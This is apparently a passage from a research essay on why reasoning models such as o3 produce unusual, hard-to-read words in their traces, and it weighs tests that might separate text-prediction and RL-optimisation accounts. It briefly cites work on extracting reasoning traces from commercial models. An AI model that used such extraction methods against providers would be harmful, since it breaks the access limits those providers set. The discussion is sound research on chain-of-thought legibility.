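Outsiders can't test the models with the strangest traces. They have to rely on excerpts that OpenAI and its evaluators release, unless they can extract traces themselves. According to Sullivan and Koller, a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues on stealing reasoning traces from commercial models also found text that people can't read. But even complete traces wouldn't be enough for the first two tests. Both need o3's base model, and the second also needs another RL run on the scale of the original.

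Undisclosed training is a worse obstacle because it changes what a result means. GPT-5's use of "marinade" seems to support the continuation account in test 2, unless OpenAI trained GPT-5 on o3's traces. Undisclosed fine-tuning on cleaned-up traces could likewise make test 5 look easy.

Faulty hosting can also spoil tests of open models, as it did with Jose's R1 traces. Testers should therefore host the weights themselves, or at least check that the model reaches its published accuracy before drawing conclusions from its wording.

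OpenAI could answer part of the question without releasing any weights by counting how often a few dozen unusual words appear in traces on the same science questions at four stages: in the model that o3's RL started from, after any midtraining on other models' traces, after capabilities RL, and after safety training. If the starting model solved a quarter of the questions, conditioning could not fully explain an increase of more than fourfold on those questions during capabilities RL. If most of the increase came before capabilities RL, o3 would have learned the words as text.

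### The version that no observation could settle

If a model is trained to the optimum with a KL penalty, on problems where it writes the whole output, it can be described either as a text predictor that has taken the reward as evidence or as the best possible policy for the reward with that penalty. Both descriptions imply the same probability for every token after every text, so none of the five tests could distinguish them.

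Looking inside the network might not settle which account is right. To choose its next token, a model trained for reward needs the token's probability in ordinary text and the amount by which the token improves the chance of reward. One network might compute these two quantities separately and then combine them, while another might compute the result directly. Interpretability researchers could perhaps tell which a given network does. But if the network computed the two quantities separately, someone who calls the trace text prediction could point to the part that predicts text, and someone who disagrees could point to the part that decides what to write.
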